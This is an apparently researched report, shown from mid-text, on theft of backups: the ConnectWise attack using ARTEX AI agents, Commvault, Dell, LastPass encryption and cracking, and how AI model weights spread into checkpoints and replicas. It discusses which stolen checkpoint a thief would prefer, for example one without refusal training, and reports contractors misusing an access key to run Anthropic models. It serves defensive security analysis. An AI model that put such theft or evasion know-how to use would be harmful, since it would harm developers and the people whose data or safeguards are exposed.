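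Findings differ on how far the intruder got elsewhere. Huntress found that ConnectWise programs had given themselves extra administrative roles in nearly 50 tenants, while the security company Todyl examined nine tenants and found no new accounts, changed permissions or lasting access, as Inside IT's *Hacker manipulieren M365-Mandanten über Backup-Dienst* (2026) reported. These findings can easily both be correct, because Todyl's sample was small. The one log that Huntress studied closely showed no sign that anyone had opened emails or files, though some kinds of reading leave no entry there.

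The published totals also count different things:

| Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 162 | Tenants with confirmed unauthorised sign-ins by the evening of 16 October | IntelFusions |
| 173 | The same, after further analysis | Inside IT |
| Almost 1,000 | Tenants where Huntress saw sign-in activity from the same address | Heaton |
| More than 2,250 | Tenants that the attackers reached, according to Microsoft | Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* |
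| More than 2,300 | IT companies that lost the backup service during the shutdown | Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO* |

The lowest tenant figures are probably too low. The sign-ins lasted 141 minutes, so 162 tenants would be one every 52 seconds. A thousand would be one every eight or nine seconds, which is much closer to the gaps of a few seconds that Huntress described. The highest figure may include failed attempts.

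### The shutdown and what ConnectWise could not see

ConnectWise first detected the attack on Wednesday 14 October, according to *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026). The earliest event in Huntress's timeline is at 03:44 UTC on the 15th, which was late Wednesday evening at ConnectWise's headquarters in Florida, so the two dates may agree. Huntress published a warning on the 16th. By the 17th, ConnectWise had suspended the service and revoked its own access to customers' tenants. Further attempts with the old credential then failed.

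ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, said in an interview that there was "zero evidence" that anyone had accessed the stored backups, which the company encrypts and keeps separately (Haranas, 2026, *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack, M365 Update*). That may well be true, but it offers customers limited comfort. The credential gave access to the live mailboxes that were being backed up, so an intruder could read the mail there without needing the backups.

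Raissipour also said the company had seen no activity in two related services, which it had suspended only as a precaution. One of them was Cloud Management, but in Huntress's example a Cloud Management program had made itself Global Administrator. Raissipour later told Kovar that ConnectWise has no view into its customers' tenants, which may explain the discrepancy. An intruder who pretends to be the backup program connects straight to Microsoft, so ConnectWise's own systems may record nothing.

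The service came back on 28 October, 11 days after the suspension. In the meantime customers could not make scheduled backups, open their archives or restore anything. Suspending the service was the safe response to the stolen credential, but it left customers exposed to the data loss that backups are meant to prevent. ConnectWise had to replace the credentials of a system with more than 4,000 components in Microsoft's cloud, and the work was delayed a couple of days while Microsoft checked that ConnectWise owned the newly registered program. ConnectWise also turned on two-factor authentication for a few test accounts that had lacked it.

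Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group has been active since 2021 and usually steals data. According to Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026), Microsoft made the link by matching internet addresses from public reports about ConnectWise with ones from its own investigations. People rent such addresses and later give them up, so the match would be thin evidence if it came from an outsider, but Microsoft runs the system the attackers were signing in to and can presumably see more than it published.

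ARTEX is a program that directs a team of AI agents through a break-in, from choosing a way in to copying out data. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, had released it openly for people to test their own systems, then withdrew it in October after attacks on banks in South Korea and Japan. Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and said the group had several times gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. A simple script can try a stolen credential on a list of tenants, so the agents probably helped more with finding targets and widening access, which would otherwise have required a person's judgment.

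### Commvault and Dell

Intruders had done something similar to Commvault, another large backup company, a year and a half earlier. In February 2025, Microsoft warned Commvault that state-backed hackers were in Commvault's cloud environment. They had used a previously unknown flaw in the company's web server. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the hackers may have taken secrets from Metallic, Commvault's backup service for Microsoft 365, and that this had given them access to some customers' tenants. Commvault said that only a few customers were affected and that nobody had reached the backup data it stored. Its statement closely resembles ConnectWise's and has the same weakness, since neither company said much about the original data.

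CISA advised customers to accept sign-ins by the backup program only from Commvault's own internet addresses, where their set-up allowed it. Such a rule would have stopped a thief signing in from a rented server, but Microsoft offered it at the time only for programs registered in the customer's own tenant. Microsoft described ConnectWise's program as a "multi-tenant application" (quoted in Burke, 2026, *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*), meaning that the vendor had registered it once for all customers.

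The Dell case involved RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, which replicates virtual machines to a second site as they change. In February 2026, researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant reported that a group with suspected links to China had been exploiting the product since at least mid-2024. Dell had left a fixed administrator login in the software, so anyone who discovered it could take control of any installation they could reach over the network. The group installed hidden remote-access programs and moved on to other machines.

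The researchers described RecoverPoint as a foothold and did not report that the group had read the replicas. A replication system is still a good place to hide because it has to be connected to the machines it copies, it runs day and night, and companies often cannot install their usual security software on it. The group kept its access for about a year and a half before the flaw became public.

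### Why choose the backup?

Intruders seldom explain their choices, but in March 2020 the operators of Maze, a ransomware group, told the news site BleepingComputer that they downloaded victims' backups because the sensitive files were certain to be there, which saved them from searching. They said cloud backups were even easier to steal because they could log in and download them without setting off the victim's own theft-detection software. Another ransomware group, DoppelPaymer, had published the login for a victim's backup software to show how much it controlled. Both groups made money by frightening people, so some of this was advertising, but the reasoning is sound enough and can be checked against the later cases.

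The best-supported explanation is that intruders target backups because they can find everything in one place. SonicWall had gathered the settings of thousands of separate networks into one service, and ConnectWise had one credential for all its customers. An intruder could do the hard part once instead of breaking into each organisation. Any supplier that sells backup as a service concentrates data in this way, and a customer cannot see this because its account shows only its own data.

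The recent cases do not quite fit the motive of Maze, a ransomware group that wanted embarrassing files. Much of what intruders took from SonicWall, GoTo, ConnectWise and Commvault was useful for getting into other systems: firewall settings, login details, or permission to read mailboxes. Microsoft and SonicWall blamed states for some of these attacks, and a spy has good reason to choose a means of access over documents that immediately start going out of date.

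The idea that bulk reading goes unnoticed has weaker support. A backup program has to read everything, so a thief using its identity can do the same without new permissions. That worked at LastPass, where investigators could not tell the thief from the engineer. But SonicWall noticed the downloads, and the ConnectWise intruder stood out by signing in from the wrong address and changing administrative roles, which a backup program rarely needs to do. An intruder who only read data, from the usual address at the usual time, would be harder to spot and, if never detected, would not appear in any list of known cases.

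Responsibility for a backup is often split between companies, which slows the defence. In the ConnectWise case, the supplier could replace the credential but could not see into the tenants. Customers could see the sign-ins but had to rely on the supplier to replace the credential. The IT companies in between had to find out which of their customers had the program and disable it in each tenant. SonicWall's customers had to change the passwords on their own firewalls after a theft from storage they did not run. None of this shows that intruders chose these targets because responsibility was divided. They may have gone wherever they could get access and benefited from the confusion afterwards.

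Old data makes a theft worse for the people it describes, as former customers of Blackbaud found. Its appeal to a thief depends on what the thief wants. Names, birth dates and medical details stay useful for years, so an extortionist gains from a backup that still contains them after the live database has dropped them. Old passwords are often worthless, so a spy looking for a way in would rather have last night's copy than one from 2015. The Uber intruders got the old data only because it was in the files their key opened.

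### How often does this happen?

No well-known public count of data breaches seems to list the theft of backups separately. The US health department's list of medical breaches, one of the most detailed, records whether the data was in email, on a laptop or on a network server, among other places, but has no category for backups. Most breach laws require a company to report whose data it lost and what kind, and focus less on which copy the thief took. A theft like the one from SonicWall may not appear in such lists, because firewall settings are mostly not personal data.

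Ransomware surveys measure damage to backups rather than theft. In a 2023 survey of about 1,200 organisations that had suffered an attack, the backup company Veeam found that attackers had targeted backups in at least 93% of cases and that three-quarters of victims had lost at least some of their backups. Veeam sells protection against this, so it has an interest in high figures. Attackers target backups because a victim that can restore its data has less reason to pay. They may also copy the backups before deleting them, as Maze said it did, but the survey does not show how often.

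Deletion is also much easier to discover than theft. A company that needs its backup after an attack finds out the same day that it is gone, whereas a thief who copies a backup leaves the original in place and working. Destroying backups is probably far more common than stealing them, but the number of known thefts is a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the real number is.

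## Did encryption protect the stolen backups?

LastPass, GoTo and SonicWall had each encrypted at least some of the data that thieves stole from them. The encryption helped, but less than the companies' first announcements suggested. At LastPass, the thief took an unencrypted customer list and encrypted passwords in the same intrusion, and US investigators believe that thieves have since decrypted some of the passwords.

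Encryption protected the stolen backups only where thieves could neither find the key nor guess the password it came from. LastPass encrypted the vaults with AES, a standard cipher, using 256-bit keys. There are 2^256 possible keys, far too many for anyone to try them all. Thieves got through LastPass's outer layer of encryption by finding a stored key, and they seem to have opened some customers' vaults by guessing passwords.

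### Who holds the key

Suppose three thieves want the bookseller's nightly backup, which is stored in an Amazon S3 bucket. The first carries a disk out of Amazon's data centre. The second has copied an access key that can fetch the backup. The third has taken over an administrator's account and can change any permission in the bookseller's cloud account. Encryption stops some or all of them, depending on who holds the encryption key.

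By default, Amazon holds the encryption keys for files stored in S3, so the encryption protects only against someone who steals the physical disk. According to AWS, S3 encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a root key that Amazon regularly changes. But once a request passes the permission checks, AWS says, "there is no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects". A company that describes its backups as encrypted may mean only this default encryption.

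The bookseller can instead use a managed key service, which Amazon calls KMS. When a file arrives, S3 gets a new data key from the service, encrypts the file with it, and stores an encrypted copy of the data key beside the file. To read the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key back to the service, which decrypts it only if the caller has permission to use the main key. The main key never leaves the service unencrypted, and the bookseller can set permissions on it and audit its use, according to AWS's *How Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3) uses Amazon KMS*. A thief whose access key can fetch files but cannot use the main key gets an error message. If the access key has both permissions, as it must for any program that restores backups, the thief can read the files. A thief with administrator access can usually grant the missing permission, though the change is logged.

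Under LastPass's method, S3 keeps no copy of the encryption key sent with each request, so a customer who loses the key loses the file, according to AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)*. Since the cloud account does not contain this key, the thief with the access key and the one with the administrator's account both have to find it elsewhere to read the backup, whatever their permissions.

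The bookseller can also encrypt the backup before uploading it, so that Amazon never sees its contents, according to AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption*. This also protects the backup from an intruder inside Amazon's servers, where a key sent with a request is briefly held in memory. Mogull (2026), in *AWS Ends SSE-C Encryption, and a Ransomware Vector*, considers that danger remote because capturing customers' keys would break Amazon's contracts and might well put it out of business. He still encrypts his own backups before they leave his computer.

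| Who holds the encryption key | Thief with the disk | Thief with the access key | Thief with an administrator's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cannot read the backup | Can read it | Can read it |
| Managed key service | Cannot read it | Can read it only with permission to use the main key | Can usually read it after changing permissions |
| Customer, who sends the key with each request | Cannot read it | Cannot read it | Cannot read it without finding the key elsewhere |
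| Customer, who encrypts before upload | Cannot read it | Cannot read it | Cannot read it without finding the key elsewhere |

None of this prevents deletion. A thief whose credential allows it can destroy a backup without being able to read a word of it.

LastPass used both of the stronger methods, one for each layer of encryption. The outer layer failed because one engineer's vault contained both the access key and the means of unlocking the storage key.

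A managed key service might not have protected the backups better. If the engineer's credentials had carried permission to decrypt, the intruder would not have needed a storage key. But nobody can copy the main key out of such a service, so the intruder could not have taken an encrypted copy of it from a source code repository.

### Amazon's new default

Few companies used LastPass's method. Mogull wrote that he had never come across anyone using it. AWS considers it impractical for most customers, because they must give the key to every person and program that reads a file.

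Amazon announced on 19 November 2025 that it would turn the method off by default, and began deploying the change on 6 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026). New buckets, and existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted this way, cannot store such files unless the owner turns the method on. Amazon left existing buckets unchanged in accounts that already used the method, according to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*. The deployment covered 37 regions but excluded Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, where drones had damaged Amazon's data centres in March.

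Mogull described the change in January as the end of the method, but Amazon still offers it to customers who ask. The block applies only to requests that write files, so an owner with the right key can still read old files.

Mogull attributed the change to ransom attacks. A thief with permission to read and write files could download each one, upload it again encrypted with their own key, delete the original and leave a ransom note. Amazon never kept the key, so it could not help the owner. The managed key service is harder to abuse this way because it waits at least seven days before deleting a key, and the attempt is easy to notice. Mogull said this kind of attack was never common.

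The new default therefore protects mainly against losing files. It would have made no difference to the theft from LastPass, because LastPass had deliberately chosen the old encryption method and already had files that used it. The new default may weaken protection against theft for a few customers, if they move to a managed key service and give one access key permission to both fetch and decrypt backups. A thief who stole that access key would not need the second secret that the old method required.

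### How many people should hold a key?

Four LastPass employees each had the decryption key, and the intruder needed to compromise only one of them. Suppose each employee had a 5% chance of having their vault breached in a given year, and that these risks were independent. The chance that all four vaults stayed safe that year would be 0.95^4, or about 81.5%, leaving an 18.5% chance that at least one was breached.

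LastPass could have split the key into four pieces so that any two would rebuild it and one alone would be useless. A thief would then have to compromise at least two people. The chance that exactly one vault is compromised is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95^3, or 17.1%. Subtracting this from the 18.5% chance that at least one is compromised leaves 1.4% for two or more, which makes the theft of the key 13 times less likely.

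Splitting the key also makes it easier to lose. Suppose that after a disaster each of four holders has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable or having lost their copy. If any one holder can recover the key, the company loses it only when all four fail, a chance of about 1 in 160,000. If two holders are needed, the company loses the key when at least three fail, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2,100. The extra protection justifies that increase, but it would not justify requiring all four holders, which would raise the chance of loss to 18.5%.

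The 1.4% figure depends heavily on assuming independence, which did not hold at LastPass. All four holders worked under the same lax rules on home computers and linked accounts. They all kept the key in the same product, so one flaw in it could have exposed every copy. The intruder also had internal documents to help choose whom to attack, and could have tried a second holder if the first one's computer had been more secure.

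Suppose instead that nobody attacks the holders in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth a capable group attacks all four, with a 50% chance of success against each. Each holder's average risk is still 5% a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is now 9.4% a year, and the chance that at least two are is 6.9%, so requiring two holders cuts the risk by only about a quarter.

A second holder adds the most protection when that person's computer, login method and manager all differ from the first holder's. The computer that combines the pieces of the key also needs protection. If both holders send their pieces to one laptop, an intruder on that laptop can get the whole key without attacking the other holder.

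### Why a new key does not protect a stolen copy

Companies usually change their keys after a theft. This can stop the thief from taking more data, but it doesn't protect the data already stolen.

Suppose the bookseller encrypts Monday's backup with key A before uploading it, and a thief copies the file on Tuesday. On Wednesday the bookseller discovers the theft, creates key B and re-encrypts every backup in the bucket. The thief's copy is still encrypted with key A, so the thief can open it if they have that key or find it five years later.

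If the thief has only the file, the bookseller can destroy every copy of key A so that the thief can't obtain one later. It must first re-encrypt its own files with a new key, or it will lose access to them. It must also search carefully for copies of key A, which may survive in a password vault, an old code repository or another backup.

At LastPass, Amazon's servers removed the outer layer of encryption from the backups before sending them to the intruder.

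When Amazon's managed key service rotates a main key, it creates new key material for future use and keeps every old version to decrypt old files. According to AWS, this does not re-encrypt existing data or help if a thief already has one of the data keys. In separate guidance, AWS advises customers not to rotate these keys unless a regulation or contract requires it.

Amazon's advice makes sense for a main key that never leaves the service, but not for one that people and programs could copy, like LastPass's storage key.

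Master passwords work the same way. A customer who chose a new one in 2023 protected the vault on LastPass's servers, but the stolen copy still opened with the old password. The only remedy was to replace the secrets stored in the vault. Changing a bank password takes a few minutes. The private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can't be changed, so the owner has to create a new wallet and move the money there before the thief takes it. For a passport number or a confidential note, there may be no remedy.

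### Guessing a master password

Anyone with a stolen vault can guess a master password, calculate the encryption key from it and see whether the vault decrypts. LastPass can limit wrong guesses on its own website, but not against a stolen copy.

LastPass slows down each guess at a master password with PBKDF2, which runs a one-way calculation called a hash function many times in a row. The first round hashes the master password with the customer's username, and each later round hashes the password with the previous result. The ICO recorded that LastPass's default was 100,100 rounds at the time of the theft and is now 600,000. A customer who logs in barely notices the delay, but a thief has to do the same work for every guess. Because the username is included, two customers with the same master password get different keys, so the thief also has to repeat the work for each vault.

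Cryptographers measure the strength of a password in bits of entropy. A password with *H* bits is one picked at random from 2^*H* equally likely possibilities. On average, a thief finds it about halfway through the list, after 2^(*H*−1) guesses. The average time is therefore:

time = 2^(*H*−1) × iterations ÷ rate

A 40-bit password, slightly weaker than eight random lower-case letters and digits, takes about 550 billion guesses to find on average. If the thief's hardware can do 10 billion iterations a second and each guess takes 100,100 iterations, it makes about 100,000 guesses a second and finds the password in about 64 days on average. At 600,000 iterations per guess, it needs about 382 days.

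| Password entropy | 1,000 iterations | 100,100 iterations | 600,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 54 seconds | 1.5 hours | 9 hours |
| 40 bits | 15 hours | 64 days | 382 days |
| 50 bits | 1.8 years | 179 years | 1,070 years |
| 60 bits | 1,800 years | 183,000 years | 1.1 million years |

These times depend on the assumed rate, and a thief can shorten them by using more machines. A hundred machines at that rate would need 15 hours instead of 64 days. Krebs on Security mentioned systems that can make millions of guesses a second. At 100,100 iterations a guess, even one million guesses a second would require ten times the assumed rate, so the times in the table may be too long.

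A better password helps far more than extra iterations. Going from 100,100 iterations to 600,000 multiplies the thief's work by six, equivalent to adding 2.6 bits of entropy to the password. Adding one word picked at random from a list of 7,776 multiplies the work by 7,776.

In December 2022, LastPass told customers who had followed its default settings that guessing their master password would take "millions of years" with generally available technology, and that they did not need to do anything. At the assumed rate, the estimate is true of passwords with about 63 bits of entropy or more, such as ten characters picked at random from a keyboard. Few people pick a password at random if they have to remember it. They use names, dates and familiar phrases. A thief tries the most likely of these first, which may include a 40-character song lyric, so the formula overstates how long such passwords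 last.

A thief who isn't targeting a particular customer can also skip any vault that proves difficult. At the assumed rate, trying the million most common passwords on one vault takes ten seconds. Doing the same to all 1.2 million stolen British vaults would take 141 days and open every vault whose owner had used one of those passwords. The thief could save time by using the readable website addresses to find customers with accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and trying their vaults only.

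Older accounts were the most exposed. LastPass had raised its default number of iterations several times and had required new customers to choose longer master passwords, but researchers told Krebs on Security that many old accounts apparently never received these improvements. As the first column of times in the table shows, an account still at 1,000 iterations is about a hundred times easier to break into than one at LastPass's 2022 default. Raising the number after the theft protected only the copy that LastPass still held, not the stolen one.

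### The cryptocurrency thefts

A stolen cryptocurrency key is unusually convenient for a thief because whoever has it can move the money at once, and no bank can reverse the payment.

In 2023, the security researchers Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan investigated a series of cryptocurrency thefts from dozens of people, each worth at least $100,000. According to Krebs on Security, such thefts were happening several times a month. The victims did not seem to have had the hacked email accounts or hijacked phone numbers that usually precede large cryptocurrency thefts. But all of them had at some point stored a seed phrase, the list of words that gives control of a wallet, in the notes section of their LastPass vault, and many had simple master passwords. The thieves followed a similar routine each time, quickly spreading the money over many accounts at different exchanges.

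The largest theft linked to the vaults took place on 30 January 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), someone moved about 283 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of a San Francisco resident's wallets. The coins were then worth about $150 million. The blockchain researcher ZachXBT identified the victim as Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple.

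A colleague who managed the victim's wallets would receive each private key on paper, copy it into a secure note in an online password manager and destroy the paper. Prosecutors did not name the password manager, but the two 2022 breaches they described, in which attackers stole encrypted vault data, match LastPass's.

In a preliminary analysis, Secret Service agents found no sign of a break-in on the devices that could open the account. FBI agents investigating the breach told them that thieves had used data from several customers' stolen vaults to get into those customers' accounts and take cryptocurrency. The Secret Service concluded that the people who attacked the password manager had also committed this theft.

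The agents argued by elimination, since they did not recover a cracked vault or a suspect's computer. The argument is still fairly strong, because dozens of victims had little in common except where they had stored the secret, and a separate explanation for each would be hard to believe. The evidence that the original intruder stole the money is weaker. The agents inferred this mainly from how many people such thefts would need and how fast the money moved, and someone who had bought the vaults could have worked in the same way.

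The colleague told agents that the master password in the $150 million theft was long and unique, which does not fit the pattern, because such a password should have been among the hardest to guess. The password may have been long but not very random, or the account may have been old and used few iterations. The keys may also have leaked in some other way. The whole group of thefts is stronger evidence of a link with LastPass than this one theft.

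The government traced part of the money to seven exchanges and seized cryptocurrency worth about $23.6 million at prices from February 2025. The stolen coins would have been worth about $700 million at those prices, so the government recovered about 3% of their value. Comparing the seizure with the value of the coins when they were stolen gives 16%, which is too high because the price of XRP had risen almost fivefold since the theft.

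The thefts have continued. Analysts at the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs followed more than $28 million stolen and laundered in late 2024 and early 2025, and about $7 million more from a wave they identified in September 2025. The thieves had converted most of it to bitcoin and sent it through Wasabi, a service that combines many people's payments so that outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. The analysts matched the deposits to a group of withdrawals by comparing their timing and total value. *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* reports that the money from the September wave ended up at a Russian exchange popular with criminals. Money from an earlier phase had gone to another Russian exchange, Cryptex, which the US government sanctioned in 2024. One of the two exchanges was still receiving such funds in October 2025.

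TRM Labs regards this as a sign that Russian criminals were involved, but does not claim to know who broke into LastPass. Its tracing is better evidence of who handled the money than of how the thieves got the keys. The company also thinks its $35 million total is probably only a fraction of the losses. Monahan estimates the losses since the breach at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is plausible because one theft accounts for $150 million.

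On 20 November 2025, eight months after the Justice Department filed its complaint, Britain's Information Commissioner published a very different assessment. He wrote that he had seen no evidence during his investigation that the intruder had read the contents of any vault.

The British and American findings can both be accurate. The Commissioner investigated personal accounts in the UK, relied largely on information from LastPass, and described only what he had seen. A British customer who lost cryptocurrency might not have connected the loss with LastPass, or might have reported it to the police instead.

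His reasoning about the encryption is less convincing. He wrote that the intruder could not have read a vault without the master password, which is true but leaves out that the intruder might guess it. Elsewhere in the decision he acknowledged that customers might still face brute-force attacks. The American evidence makes it likely that thieves have opened at least some vaults. Nobody has published an estimate of how many, and the number can still grow.

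## How do model weights end up in backups and replicas?

AI developers save a model's weights many times during training so that hardware failures, which happen every few hours, don't destroy months of work. They copy the weights again when they release the model so that it can run in several places at once. Any complete copy is enough to run the model, including one that somebody meant to delete.

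A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. The copies that developers make during training are several times larger.

### Checkpoints

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of training Meta's Llama 3 in which unexpected failures stopped the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. More than half the failures were in GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculations. Thousands of GPUs train a large model together, each holding part of it, so one failure usually stops them all. The developer therefore saves the state of training at regular intervals and restarts from the latest checkpoint. With an hour between checkpoints, a failure can waste up to an hour's work on every GPU.

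A checkpoint contains much more than the weights the model runs on. Training changes each weight in steps too small for a two-byte number to record, so the training program also keeps a more precise master copy. The optimiser, the part of the program that sets the size of each step, keeps two running averages for every weight.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for one trillion weights |
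|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Optimiser data | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The optimiser data takes up the most space in a checkpoint, and training cannot restart properly without it, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). Some programs leave the working weights out of the checkpoint because they can be recreated by rounding the master copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights at about 840 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight. At that rate, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would need 12 terabytes.

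A checkpoint has to be stored somewhere the failure won't reach. Han and colleagues built a system that keeps recent changes in the training machine's memory, with a second copy in the memory of a neighbouring machine. Less often, it sends a full checkpoint to remote storage, which could be a service such as Amazon S3. Training can restart from local memory if the program crashes, from the neighbouring machine's copy if the machine dies, and from remote storage if a whole rack loses power. The researchers tested the system on only 16 GPUs, so the largest developers may store checkpoints differently, but remote storage is the usual last resort in training systems of any size.

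Copies in memory disappear when newer ones replace them or the power is cut, but copies in remote storage accumulate until someone deletes them. A 13-week training run that saves a full checkpoint to remote storage every three hours produces 728 checkpoints, which take up more than 10,000 TB for a model with a trillion weights. Keeping one a week and the latest three would leave 16 checkpoints, or 224 TB. Developers have reason to keep some old checkpoints because training can go wrong gradually without anyone noticing.

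Many of the files in this storage would be useless to a thief without the rest of the set. Each GPU typically saves only its own share of the optimiser data, and some newer systems save only what has changed. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes one that saves fast-changing layers of the model more often than slow ones, then assembles a full checkpoint from the latest version of each layer. But the developer has to retrieve the whole set quickly after every failure, so a credential that can restore a checkpoint usually gives access to all of its parts. The weights may be even easier to steal. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that training programs typically save them as a single file so that the model is ready to use at any time.

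### Copies that people forget

Storage systems can also copy model weights automatically. Suppose an administrator schedules a nightly snapshot of the disks where researchers keep checkpoints, and keeps each snapshot for 30 days. On Tuesday a researcher deletes an old checkpoint to free space and sees only an empty folder. Monday night's snapshot still contains the checkpoint, so for the next month anyone who can restore that snapshot can recover the weights. If a second schedule copies the snapshots to another site, the weights are there too.

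The administrator can exclude checkpoints from the backup schedule, since 14 TB of new data at every save would quickly fill the storage. But somebody has to remember to exclude them for each new disk.

People also copy weights to work with them. RAND (2024), a US research institute, named five settings in which developers have to protect weights: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, the service for customers, and installations run by other organisations. A researcher who wants to retrain the model on a new task, or convert it to another format, may make a full copy and leave it in place long after the work is done.

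### Copies that serve users

After the main training run, developers train the model further, for example to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Each version they keep takes up another 2 TB.

To serve users, a group of GPUs has to hold all of a model's weights in memory. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 TB, which requires at least 11 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. A busy service runs many such groups, and each has to load the weights whenever it starts. Fetching 2 TB from another region at ten gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes, while fetching it from nearby storage at 400 gigabits a second takes 40 seconds. A developer that serves users from ten regions therefore has good reason to store a copy in each, which adds up to 20 TB, not counting the copies in memory.

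These regional production copies also serve as backups of the finished model, because a copy in one region can replace one lost in another. They cannot restart an interrupted training run because they lack the optimiser data, so a developer training its next model still needs checkpoints. These checkpoints are often the only copies of a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Which copy would a thief want?

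For most thieves, the 2 TB of finished weights is worth more than a 14 TB checkpoint. It is the version the developer has tested and customers pay to use, and it is a seventh of the size. To run it, a thief needs only the model's architecture (how the weights fit together) and enough GPUs. RAND thought a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief could also shrink the file to about 0.5 TB by rounding each weight to half a byte, though the model would lose some quality.

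The other 12 TB would help someone continue the developer's own training from exactly where it stopped. That also takes the training data, the software and a very large number of GPUs, so the extra data would interest a rival developer or a state. Even they could manage without it, since people regularly retrain openly published models from the weights alone, with a fresh optimiser.

A thief may find only a checkpoint, but it still contains the model. They can keep the working weights, or round the master copy to lower precision, and discard the rest.

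A spy who wants the model early may prefer a late checkpoint to the finished weights. A checkpoint from the last week of the main training run contains nearly everything the model learns in that run, and it exists well before the developer has finished testing and releasing the model. It also lacks the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a thief would not have to remove those refusals, as they probably could with the finished weights.

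### How weights differ from passwords

After the thefts, SonicWall's customers could change the passwords on their firewalls, and LastPass's customers could change those in their vaults. But a stolen model keeps working even if its developer trains a better one.

Cancelling a stolen access key does not stop a thief who has copied a model's weights and runs them elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the access within 90 minutes. It could do so because the contractors were using the models on its own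 systems and nobody had taken the weights. Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2025 for concentrating on weights, which a thief could run on outside machines without the company's monitoring and safeguards.

A thief who has the key to an encrypted file of model weights gets the whole model at once, with nothing left to guess. At LastPass, by contrast, an inner layer of encryption still protected customers' passwords after the intruder had got through the outer one.

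Model weights lose value as other developers catch up. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the US lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That month the Chinese company Zhipu AI released a model that could match the latest US models at finding security bugs but trailed them at other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. If Sacks was right, a Chinese rival that stole a new American model would gain less than a year, and one that stole last year's model might gain nothing. His figure is a rough guide at best. Alex Stamos, once Facebook's security chief, told Axios that China might well have very good models it had not shown anyone.

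A model that can help someone break into computers keeps that ability as it ages, but stealing it adds less danger once anyone can download a similar model. The risk is therefore greatest for the newest models, especially unreleased ones. Personal records in an old backup lose their value much more slowly.

### The least protected copy

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. In one category, the thief avoids the main defences, for example by finding "additional (less secure) copies" of the data. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as a backup or a research team's local copy that the security staff have not secured or do not know about. Others are left over, such as old checkpoints or a forgotten temporary copy. RAND warned that a thief can take the weights from such a copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

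Suppose a developer has ten copies of a model. Nine are well guarded, each with a 0.1% chance of theft in a given year. The tenth is a forgotten checkpoint with a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is about 5.9%. Halving the risk to all nine guarded copies reduces the overall chance only to 5.4%, whereas halving the risk to the forgotten one reduces it to 3.4%. Deleting that checkpoint reduces it to 0.9% and has no downside if the developer no longer needs it.

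A developer has to know that a checkpoint exists before securing it, so RAND's security levels include controls on how many copies there are and where they may be stored.

None of RAND's examples of this kind of theft or loss involved model weights. They include the theft of database backups from Uber and of a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had kept records of 17.5 million people. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and camera locations. Several companies have also disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data. These cases are good evidence that organisations neglect their spare copies, but weaker evidence about AI developers, whose files are much larger and harder to misplace. RAND did not estimate how many stray copies of weights exist.

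RAND also mentioned the LastPass breach, but under a different heading, as an example of an attack on outdated software, because the intruder had used an old flaw in the engineer's copy of Plex. The breach fits equally well under extra copies, since the intruder took the backups. Classifying break-ins by how the thief got in can hide how often the target was an extra copy.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

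RAND's five security levels rate developers by how capable an attacker they can probably keep out. SL1 is enough against amateurs. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

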